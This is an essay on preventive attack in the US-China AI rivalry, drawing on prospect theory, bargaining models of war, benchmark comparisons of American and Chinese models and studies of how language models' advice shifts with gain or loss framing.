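# Loss Framing, Windows of Vulnerability and Preventive Attack in AI Rivalry

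## Preventive attack and the fear of being overtaken in AI

States that expected a rival to overtake them have sometimes attacked it while they still could, which political scientists call preventive attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether leaders become more willing to coerce or attack a rival they believe is about to pull ahead in AI. The question mostly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build the world's most capable AI systems. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes their AI contest as one that will shape the global balance of power for decades. A government that believes this may have a reason to act before it falls behind.

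### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack is force used now because the attacker expects a later fight, or a later peace, to be worse as the rival grows stronger. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel's government expected to face a nuclear-armed Iraq if it waited, although Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes that the rival is about to strike. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack, but the definition depends on what the attacker believed.

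Governments tend to blur the line between pre-emptive and preventive attack because pre-emption has better legal and moral standing. The Bush administration spoke of pre-emption before it invaded Iraq in 2003, a war that most scholars class as preventive. The line is easier to draw in AI. A country whose laboratories are a year away from a powerful new system is not about to attack anyone with it, so an attack on its data centres would almost always be preventive.

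Much of the literature describes the timing of preventive attacks in terms of windows. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state expects to be unusually exposed to a rival's attack or pressure. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can act on better terms than it expects to have later. The same period can be both. If one country's new missiles enter service in 2030 and its rival's matching missiles in 2033, the three years between are an opportunity for the first country and a vulnerability for its rival. An American lead of some months in AI is likewise an opportunity for the United States and a vulnerability for its rivals, provided that a few months is long enough to use the lead.

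A state leading in AI may fear being overtaken, but a trailing state may also fear that the leader will soon be permanently out of reach. Either fear would give a state a preventive motivation, an incentive to act before its relative power declines.

### What a state might do

That incentive can lead to no action at all, or to many actions short of war. The mildest is trade denial, such as the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Stealing a rival's technology is more severe, and sabotage is more severe still. Sabotage could involve a cyberattack that ruins months of work, tampering with equipment, or killing key researchers. Air or missile strikes on data centres would be a further escalation, and general war would be the most extreme outcome. Only acts that use force count as preventive attacks, so a ban on chip sales is not one, even if it has the same motive.

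These acts also differ in visibility. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) point out that a large strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay covert. A victim that cannot identify its attacker has trouble retaliating, so a state under this kind of pressure would probably try covert means well before it sent bombers.

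Mainstream policy advice already considers preventive action against a rival's AI development. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing the most advanced AI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. Some strategists have gone further and proposed that states threaten to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI projects.

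### Why AI might shift power faster than economic growth

These writers are worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Definitions differ in the level of performance they require. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The editors of the RAND collection found that most definitions also include some degree of autonomy. These differences matter because two governments using different definitions could look at the same Chinese or American system and disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

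Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, are the closest systems to AGI today. Building one takes computing power, meaning large numbers of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. Rendall and colleagues describe how, for at least a decade, developers have improved performance by using more data and computing power. Computing power has therefore become a national resource, somewhat as oil and steel once were. Unlike an algorithm, it is physical, so a government can count it, tax it, withhold it from a rival or destroy it. Withholding chips has limits, though. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, the model was among the three most used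 on one large marketplace for AI models.

Ordinary economic growth shifts power slowly. A country with half its rival's output that grows at 5% a year while the rival grows at 2% needs about 24 years to catch up. Both sides have time to notice, rearm, find allies and negotiate. People who expect AI to shift power faster usually have in mind a feedback loop in which AI helps engineers build better AI, which then contributes more to the next generation, so that each round takes less time than the last. The loop could extend from software to the design and manufacture of chips, and success would draw in more investment. If the loop runs fast enough, the result is what writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts,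 more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Acceleration of that kind would make the same lead in time a larger advantage. If a state stayed seven months behind its rival while progress ran ten times faster, the gap would equal almost six years of progress at the present pace. Some writers conclude that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it overpower or dictate to all rivals.

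This is doubtful, because new ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they change anything on a battlefield, and spies may steal the leader's advances before the leader can use them. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Of the five ways CNAS thinks AGI could shift power, three could clearly favour its owner: faster growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities. The other two, loss of control over the AI and political upheaval, could weaken the owner.

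The political scientist James Fearon, in the RAND collection, raises the objection most relevant to war, which is that a state with AGI would still face a rival's nuclear weapons. He doubts that any AI could reliably find and destroy them all or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, AGI might make a country much richer and stronger without letting it dictate to a nuclear-armed peer. His view seems the more persuasive one for the next few years, but it is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist, and leaders may not share it.

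### The gap in late 2026

The newest measurement to include both countries' models dates from 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines scores for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 46. The firm presents this 12-point difference as the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, not as the gap between countries. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50 points, behind five other American models, so no Chinese model can have scored higher than 50. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had 57 in October, and that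 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still. The gap between the two countries has therefore grown, unless Chinese laboratories have advanced as much in the same weeks.

These figures need careful handling because the same Chinese model had seemed almost level one day before the October release. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro in fourth place with 55 points, three behind the best American model. Then Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train their models on, make up 60% of the new index. Familiarity with public tests may explain part of the Chinese models' earlier standing, or the new tests may simply give more weight to skills in which American laboratories happen to lead.

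Other estimates measure the gap in time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by between four and 14 months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed.

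Most of the evidence points to an American lead of several months in released models, but people outside the laboratories know little about unreleased ones. A single ranking may also not capture the contest. Gul observes that American companies make long-shot attempts at AGI, while China cares more about practical uses and about spreading AI through its economy. Dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models, and different firms may lead in different areas, such as video. A Chinese official who wanted AI in every factory might feel less overtaken by a 12-point gap than an American official whose country trailed by as much.

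### Decline, belief, motive and act

Arguments about preventive war often conflate actual decline, perceived decline, the motive to act and the decision to act. Actual decline is a real fall in a state's relative power, whether or not anyone notices it. Perceived decline is a leader's belief that such a fall is happening or will happen. A leader who believes this may still have no motive to act, because the decline looks slow, the rival seems harmless or acting seems useless. Even a leader with a strong motive may do nothing, for fear of retaliation or for lack of a workable plan. A narrowing gap on an AI benchmark is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that any state is closer to attacking.

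Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much beliefs about the AI lead can differ from measurements of it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American officials and executives had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and one analyst predicted "code red" for some of them. A week later the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to write working attacks on a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The tests were preliminary and covered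 only hacking, so they do not refute a story about general ability and price, but they do show that American models still led in at least one important area. By October, as 박 reports, another Chinese model, from DeepSeek, ranked second in the world on a different test of cyber skills.

AI may be unusually prone to such swings. Rendall and colleagues note that planes and missiles can be counted, while measures of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and each could believe it is losing ground to the other, even though they cannot both be right. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long approach to AGI in which neither state knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same collection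 that speed itself is the hazard because it pushes companies and states to cut corners. Both agree that uncertainty would be high for some time.

Whether a state attacks depends more on what its leaders believe about the balance of power than on the actual balance, though the actual balance strongly affects how the attack turns out. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, even if they are mistaken. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, but a government convinced that its deterrent was about to fail might still feel compelled to strike first, as Brundage warns.

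Loss framing and the bargaining logic of shifting power could each explain why leaders who believe their state is declining would use force. In loss framing, leaders judge outcomes against a reference point, and those who see themselves as losing ground may take gambles they would otherwise refuse, as prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, would predict. The bargaining explanation requires no bias. It rests on the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so even a rival that weighs the odds calmly may prefer to fight now. If the bargaining explanation is right, the size and speed of the expected shift in power should matter most, along with the chance that force would stop it. If loss framing is at work, two leaders with the same forecasts and the same odds could choose differently because only one of them sees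 the present as a loss. Both explanations can be tested against the record of states that have faced this choice since 1914, including those that held back.

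## Prospect theory and risk-taking by leaders who face a loss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options, rather than how they should. Economists at the time mostly relied on expected utility theory, in which a person values each final outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. In that theory, describing an outcome as a gain or as a loss makes no difference.

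Kahneman and Tversky found that people were much more willing to gamble when they faced losses than when they faced gains. When offered either a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds or an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 80% of people took the certain gain, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same sums were losses, 92% gambled, although they would lose more on average by doing so. A leader who must either accept decline or launch a risky attack also faces a choice between a certain loss and a gamble.

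### How the theory works

The reference point against which people judge outcomes is often the status quo, but it may also be something that a person used to have, expects to have or feels entitled to. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that most researchers now use. If x is the change from the reference point, its value v(x) is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

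v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit matters less than the one before, and doubling a loss makes it only about 1.84 times as bad. This flattening makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, often written λ, which makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. The people Tversky and Kahneman tested would typically accept a 50-50 bet that could lose them $100 only if it could win them about $202.

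People also misweight probabilities. In the 1992 version, a probability p receives the weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 50% chance of a loss counts as about 45%, while a 1% chance counts as about 4%. If a gamble has several possible losses, the formula applies to the chance of doing at least that badly, and the weight of each loss is the difference between one step and the next.

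All these figures are medians from just 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. When the chance of a loss was 50% or more, the students preferred the gamble in 87% of choices. When it was 10% or less, they preferred the sure loss in 80%. People who face a loss therefore tend to gamble when the loss is likely, but to accept a sure loss when it is unlikely.

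### A worked example

Suppose a state will certainly lose 20 units of power because of a rival's growth if it does nothing. If it attacks, it has an even chance of losing nothing and an even chance of losing 42 units. The average loss from attacking is 21 units, so a state that compared only averages would wait.

Under the 1992 value function, with the probabilities left unweighted for simplicity, the certain loss scores −2.25 × 20^0.88, or about −31.4. The attack scores half of −2.25 × 42^0.88, or about −30.2. The attack scores higher, so the state gambles even though attacking has the worse average outcome.

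The result changes if the state's leaders have already accepted the reduced position as their new reference point. Waiting then counts as no loss and scores 0. A successful attack would be a gain of 20, worth about 14, and a failed one would be a loss of 22, worth about −34. The average is about −10, so the leaders reject the gamble.

| Reference point | Score for waiting | Score for attacking | Choice |
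|---|---|---|---|
| The old position | −31.4 | −30.2 | Attack |
| The new position, 20 lower | 0 | −10.1 | Wait |

The odds and the final outcomes are the same in both rows. Kahneman and Tversky had already observed in 1979 that people who have not accepted their losses are likely to take gambles they would otherwise reject.

In the first row, the state gambles because of the exponent, which makes a loss of 42 seem less than twice as bad as a loss of 20. Writers on foreign policy often attribute such gambles to loss aversion, but the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both scores in that row and so has no effect on the choice. In the second row, where the attack could bring either a gain or a loss, loss aversion makes the state more cautious. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares risky choices by people and language models, notes that because the coefficient multiplies all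 losses equally, choices among losses alone cannot separate a person's loss aversion from how consistently that person picks the better-scoring option.

The effect is also small. To escape a certain loss of 20, the state would accept an even chance of losing at most about 44, an average loss of 22, which is 10% more than the certain one. With the 1992 probability weights, the maximum rises to about 49, an average loss of 24.5. A bias of this size could tip a close decision, but it could not by itself explain an attack that leaders knew to be far worse than waiting. Reading Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a gamble against certain decline therefore raises the question of whether the gap between attacking and waiting was that narrow.

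A small chance of disaster makes a state that faces a loss less willing to attack. Suppose the attack carries a 1% chance of losing 500, perhaps through nuclear retaliation, a 49% chance of losing 42 and a 50% chance of losing nothing. Even with unweighted probabilities, the attack's score falls to about −35, and the state waits. With the 1992 weights, which count the 1% as about 4%, it falls to about −46. Prospect theory therefore predicts that a state facing a loss will be more cautious against a nuclear-armed rival than popular versions of the theory suggest.

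That prediction is shaky, however, because Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their weighting formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The students in their study treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, three and a half times the expected loss of $4. But Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. The theory would therefore fit a leader who dismissed a small chance of nuclear war as well as one who greatly overweighted it.

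### Evidence from citizens and politicians

The original experiments have replicated well. Researchers who put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages got the original pattern on 16 of them, although most effects were smaller than in 1979. They also compared pairs of questions to test specific predictions of the theory, and 12 of the 13 comparisons matched.

Results were weakest for the reflection effect, the switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses, which is the part of the theory most relevant to preventive attack. It appeared 73% of the time across all the relevant comparisons and countries. One comparison succeeded in only 16% of countries and another in 84%, and both asked people to choose between two gambles with no sure option. A third, which succeeded in 63% of countries, set a 0.1% chance of winning or losing 5,000 against a certain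 gain or loss of 5, so it tested a very unlikely loss rather than a likely one. The question about a certain loss of 3,000, which is closest to a declining state's choice, produced the reflection effect in all 19 countries.

Loss aversion has a longer and more complicated record. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Using 1.955 instead of 2.25 does not change the conclusion of the worked example.

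But much of this research used students. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran paid surveys with 3,000 people representative of the US population, and estimated that about half were loss tolerant, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Among 1,000 members of the public, 60% accepted this bet, which loses money on average, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students, but expected only 30% of the public to accept.

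Differences this large between people make it risky to assume that any particular leader is loss averse. In the worked example, a leader with a coefficient below about 0.92 would attack from either reference point. But Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability, so the older estimates may suit heads of government better if they resemble students more than the general public in cognitive ability.

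Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament standard choices with real payoffs, as well as some hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. *How politicians make decisions under risk* likewise reports that politicians were less inclined than students to gamble when facing losses.

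Other researchers gave members of parliament in Canada, Belgium and Israel, and just over 500 ordinary citizens in each country, a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. One version describes the options in terms of lives saved: save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other describes the same options in terms of deaths, so the certain option becomes 400 people dying. The change in wording shifted the politicians' choices about as much as the citizens'. Across both versions, politicians chose the risky option 63% of the time and citizens 54%.

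Political experience therefore does not seem to remove framing effects. *In a league of their own*, which compares Dutch local politicians with students, also finds little evidence of a gap between them, though it notes that other researchers have found one. None of these experiments put a politician in the position of a head of government deciding on war, and many members of a parliament will never hold that kind of power.

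### Applications to foreign policy

Political scientists began applying prospect theory to war and diplomacy in earnest around 1990. Robert Jervis argued in 1992 that states would sacrifice more and risk more to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, and that fear of loss would therefore cause more wars than hope of gain. A state that defends what it has should then have an advantage in bargaining, because its opponent has less reason to run risks. Deterring a rival from taking something should also be easier than making it give something up.

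Jack Levy added that people tend to adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses. If one state seizes territory from another, the winner soon regards the territory as its own, while the loser still measures its position against the old border. Both then believe they are defending what is theirs, and both may take large risks to do so. Levy also expected leaders of declining states to take excessive risks to preserve their position. An American official who regards American primacy in AI as normal could count parity with China as a loss, even if American AI were still improving.

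In her 1998 book *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, Rose McDermott tested prospect theory on decisions by American presidents. One was Jimmy Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Tehran by helicopter. By then Iranian militants had held the hostages for more than five months, diplomacy had failed, and Carter's approval ratings were falling in an election year. McDermott argues that Carter saw himself as deep in losses and took a gamble that could recover everything at once. The mission failed in the desert, and eight American servicemen died. McDermott contrasts Carter's decision with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower was in a strong position and took the cautious course of refusing to back the British and French attack on Egypt.

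Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, opposed the rescue and resigned over it. He had access to the same intelligence as Carter, which makes the two men useful to compare when testing loss framing. But they disagreed about the odds as well as the frame, since Vance expected Iran to release the hostages eventually if the United States was patient. A historian cannot easily tell which disagreement mattered more.

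### Objections

Most uses of prospect theory in international relations allow the reference point to be chosen after the fact. A historian who knows that a leader gambled can nearly always find something the leader had lost or feared losing, and present it as the reference point. The theory does not prevent this, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available". A leader might compare the present with last year's position, a promise to voters or a rival's progress, and each comparison could give a different prediction. Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy to the reference points of Dutch politicians. If that holds more widely, a leader whose country is declining but whose own popularity is rising may not feel any loss.

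Researchers can guard against circular reasoning by establishing a leader's reference point from speeches, diaries and minutes that predate the decision. They can also look for leaders who saw a loss coming and did nothing. McDermott did some of this by judging each president's situation separately from the risks he took and by including cautious decisions. Many shorter applications of the theory do neither and deserve less weight.

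Even when the evidence clearly shows that a leader saw the situation as a loss, prospect theory may not explain the leader's gamble, because the gamble may have been rational. A president who will certainly lose the next election without a dramatic success has little more to lose if a gamble fails. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, and it requires no psychological bias. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only if they know what the leader personally stood to gain and lose, and the records of a crisis rarely contain that information.

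Critics also doubt that choices over small sums in a laboratory resemble choices over war. Departures from expected utility theory do persist at higher stakes, at least for gains. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata let students at Beijing University win about three times their normal monthly income in one session. To give up a 5% chance of a prize, these students demanded, on average, three times the expected value of that chance. But the students could only win, and no ethics board would let researchers threaten people with losses of that size. The formula for v(x) also implies that multiplying every outcome by the same number leaves choices unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman found this roughly true for sums of up to $400, but that is a weak basis for claims about the loss of an army or a city.

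Laboratory participants usually know the odds, too, while leaders have to guess them. Chip Heath and Tversky found that people prefer betting on events in their own field of expertise to betting on chance devices with the same odds. A general who knows a lot about air strikes may therefore be too willing to bet on one. A leader's estimate of the chance of success could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, which would outweigh the small effect in the worked example.

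Finally, states usually decide in groups. Ministers may have different reference points, with the navy worried about its shrinking lead and the finance ministry about its budget, and their arguments could cancel out any individual bias. But psychologists have found since the 1960s that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, so a cabinet that agrees it is losing ground may become more willing to take risks than most of its members were beforehand. Prospect theory cannot predict which will happen, although it is easier to apply to a government in which one person effectively decides.

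These objections weaken claims that prospect theory explains a particular war, but they matter less for the narrower claim that loss framing makes some leaders more willing to gamble. The experiments support that claim reasonably well, though they also suggest that the effect is modest.

### Language models as advisers

Leaders and their staffs may increasingly consult AI language models in a crisis, so it matters whether the models' advice also depends on framing. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a series of decisions in two versions, one about gains and one about losses. In the military scenarios, the models could negotiate for a guaranteed half point of territory, match the rival's move for a 50% chance of one point, or escalate for a 25% chance of two. All three were worth the same on average.

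In a border dispute, the models chose to match the rival in 75% of the loss versions and 32% of the gain versions. In a maritime crisis, they did so in 75% of the loss versions and 45% of the gain versions. But they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions in English. When Payne translated the border dispute into French, they escalated in 6% of the loss versions and 3% of the gain versions.

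Results varied widely outside the military scenarios. In a decision about changing careers, the models were more cautious when they faced a loss, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. In a championship game, they chose the riskiest play in 86% of the loss versions and 1% of the gain versions, a far larger effect than in any military scenario. But that comparison is unfair, because the team was tied in the gain version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version, which is a good reason to gamble regardless of psychology.

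Payne also gave two of the models the same decisions as pure mathematics problems, and the framing effect disappeared. Both models identified the options as equal in value and gave indifference as their answer every time. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had also calculated the averages correctly in about 85% of its military decisions, but its choices there still shifted with the wording.

Later measurements suggest that language models show little of the loss aversion found in most human experiments. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that versions of prospect theory described the choices of eight of nine models better than the alternatives, but that their loss-aversion coefficients ranged only from 0.88 to 1.59. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) finds that larger models fit the theory better than smaller ones, but that their loss aversion remains unstable,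 with some more sensitive to losses and others to gains.

A model with low loss aversion can still give biased advice, because the loss-aversion coefficient has no effect on a choice between two losses. The five models that Payne tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. If newer models behave the same way, an official who describes a rival's progress as a threat to the country's lead could get bolder advice than one who describes the same facts as an opportunity. Officials could check for this by asking the question both ways.

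## Why a shift in power can cause war without any bias

A leader whose choices don't depend on how the options are worded could still have good reason to attack a rising rival. For decades, political scientists have linked war to shifts in relative power, though they disagree about which state is likely to start it.

### Which state attacks

In A. F. K. Organski's power-transition theory (1958), the danger comes from the rising state. He saw world politics as a hierarchy in which the leading state writes most of the rules and gains most from them. A rising state that had no part in writing the rules may resent them, and once it is nearly as strong as the leader, it has a fair chance of changing them by force. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), expecting peace while the leader was far ahead, because a challenger would lose, and war near parity if the challenger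 was dissatisfied. A satisfied challenger need not fight, which would explain why the United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war.

A state that will be stronger in ten years has little reason to fight at parity, whereas its declining rival has a strong reason to act soon. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that the most attractive way for a leading state to respond to decline was to destroy the challenger while the leading state still could. Copeland went further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that dominant powers start major wars when they expect their decline to be deep and unavoidable.

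Jack Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and whether it could win now with acceptable losses. The decline is relative, so a growing state can still have the motive if its rival is growing faster. Two states can also have it at once, as before the war of 1870, when France feared the rise of Prussia and Prussia worried about reforms to the French army.

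These disagreements affect how people read the rivalry between the United States and China. Many writers think China, the rising power, is likely to start a challenge. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition* disputes this, using the preventive-war model to question whether rising powers usually start such contests.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), could think of no case in which the preventive motive alone would have been enough to cause a war. Levy's caution seems right, since states in decline have often done nothing, and those that fought usually had other quarrels with their rivals.

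### Why the two states cannot simply make a deal

War is destructive for both sides, so a rising state and a declining one should both prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it would expect from fighting, without the damage. The rising state has a particular reason to want such a deal, because it wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that most accounts of preventive war never explain why the rising state does not offer enough to prevent an attack.

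His explanation is the commitment problem. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but no court or police force can hold it to the promise. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will have to choose between giving way and fighting at worse odds. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state has little reason to rely on the promise.

In Fearon's argument, war can start even when two states agree exactly on who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly. The declining state can attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

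The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now. But the rising state knows that, when the time comes, the declining state will prefer giving way to fighting.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1 unit per period, such as the revenue from a territory. Each state values a unit next period at d units today. This discount factor d is between 0 and 1, and is higher for more patient states. Owning the good forever is worth 1/(1 − d). A war settles ownership permanently and costs each side c. One state is declining. It would win a war today with probability p, but from the next period onwards its chance falls to q.

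If the declining state attacks now, it can expect:

p/(1 − d) − c

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it is the whole good for the current period. After that, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, because it has no need to concede more. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + d × [q/(1 − d) − c]

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives:

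p − dq > (1 − d) + c(1 − d)²

This is Fearon's condition, written in terms of the declining state's chances of winning instead of the rising state's. It applies as long as the declining state's value for fighting later, q/(1 − d) − c, is not negative. If it is negative, the rising state can take the whole good without provoking a war, and the declining state gets 0 from the next period on.

With d = 0.9, the good is worth 10 in total. Let p = 0.6. The table compares the best possible result of waiting with the result of attacking, for a war with fairly small losses and one with large losses.

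| Later chance of winning (q) | Waiting, c = 1 | Attacking, c = 1 | Waiting, c = 5 | Attacking, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.50 | 5 | 1.90 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 5.05 | 5 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 4.60 | 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 2.80 | 5 | 1.00 | 1 |

If c = 1, the declining state attacks when q falls below about 0.544, so a drop of less than six percentage points is enough to cause a war. At q = 0.5, war gives the declining state 5 and the rising state 3, and wastes 2. Both would be better off with any permanent split that gave the declining state between 50% and 70% of the good. But from the next period the rising state can push the declining state's share down to 40%, and even getting the whole good for the current period would not make up for that.

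Raising the cost of war, c, has little effect at first. An increase from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold for q only from 0.544 to 0.511. This is because the rising state bases its later concessions on what the declining state would get from a war, minus the cost of fighting, so the declining state bears most of that cost whether it fights or not.

That changes abruptly at c = 5. Attacking is then worth 1, and waiting is worth at least 1, because the declining state keeps the good for one period even if it then loses it entirely. If c is 5 or more, no shift in power, however large, makes attacking better than waiting.

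### Speed and patience

In this model, whether war occurs depends on how much power shifts in a single period, which is roughly the time the two states need to strike a new bargain. Suppose c = 1 and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If this happens in one step, the declining state attacks. If it happens in six steps of 0.05, the rising state can prevent war with concessions at every step, although it has to hand over about 95% of the good in the first period. If a new bargain takes a year, a breakthrough that transforms the balance of power within months is a single step. In this model, a slow rise to the same level of AI capability would therefore be less dangerous than a sudden one.

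Levy suggests that speed might also matter because leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise may treat how fast it is rising as a clue, and because a rapid shift leaves less time to find allies, rearm or reach an accommodation. Power can also shift abruptly, such as when a rival acquires a nuclear weapon or completes a strategic railway. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because it feared what Russia could send east once the Trans-Siberian Railway was finished.

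Patience makes attack more likely, because a leader who cares little about the future has little reason to fight over it. If d is 0.8 instead of 0.9, and c is still 1, the declining state attacks only if q falls below 0.45. Elected leaders may be impatient, because a war fought now hurts them politically, while they can leave the effects of decline to their successors. But Levy cites evidence that people discount future gains more heavily than future losses. If so, leaders could care more about future decline than their usual short-sightedness suggests.

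### How general the argument is

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) reduced the argument to a general condition. War occurs when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the disputed good after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. The condition also covers pre-emptive attack, because if striking first confers a large advantage, a side that waits gives that advantage to its enemy, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

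Powell also applied this argument to disputes over things that are sources of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, ostensibly to protect Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more. A state can sometimes survive a series of small concessions, because the other side gains only a little power from each. A concession that changes the balance all at once, such as the surrender of a mountain pass, is more dangerous.

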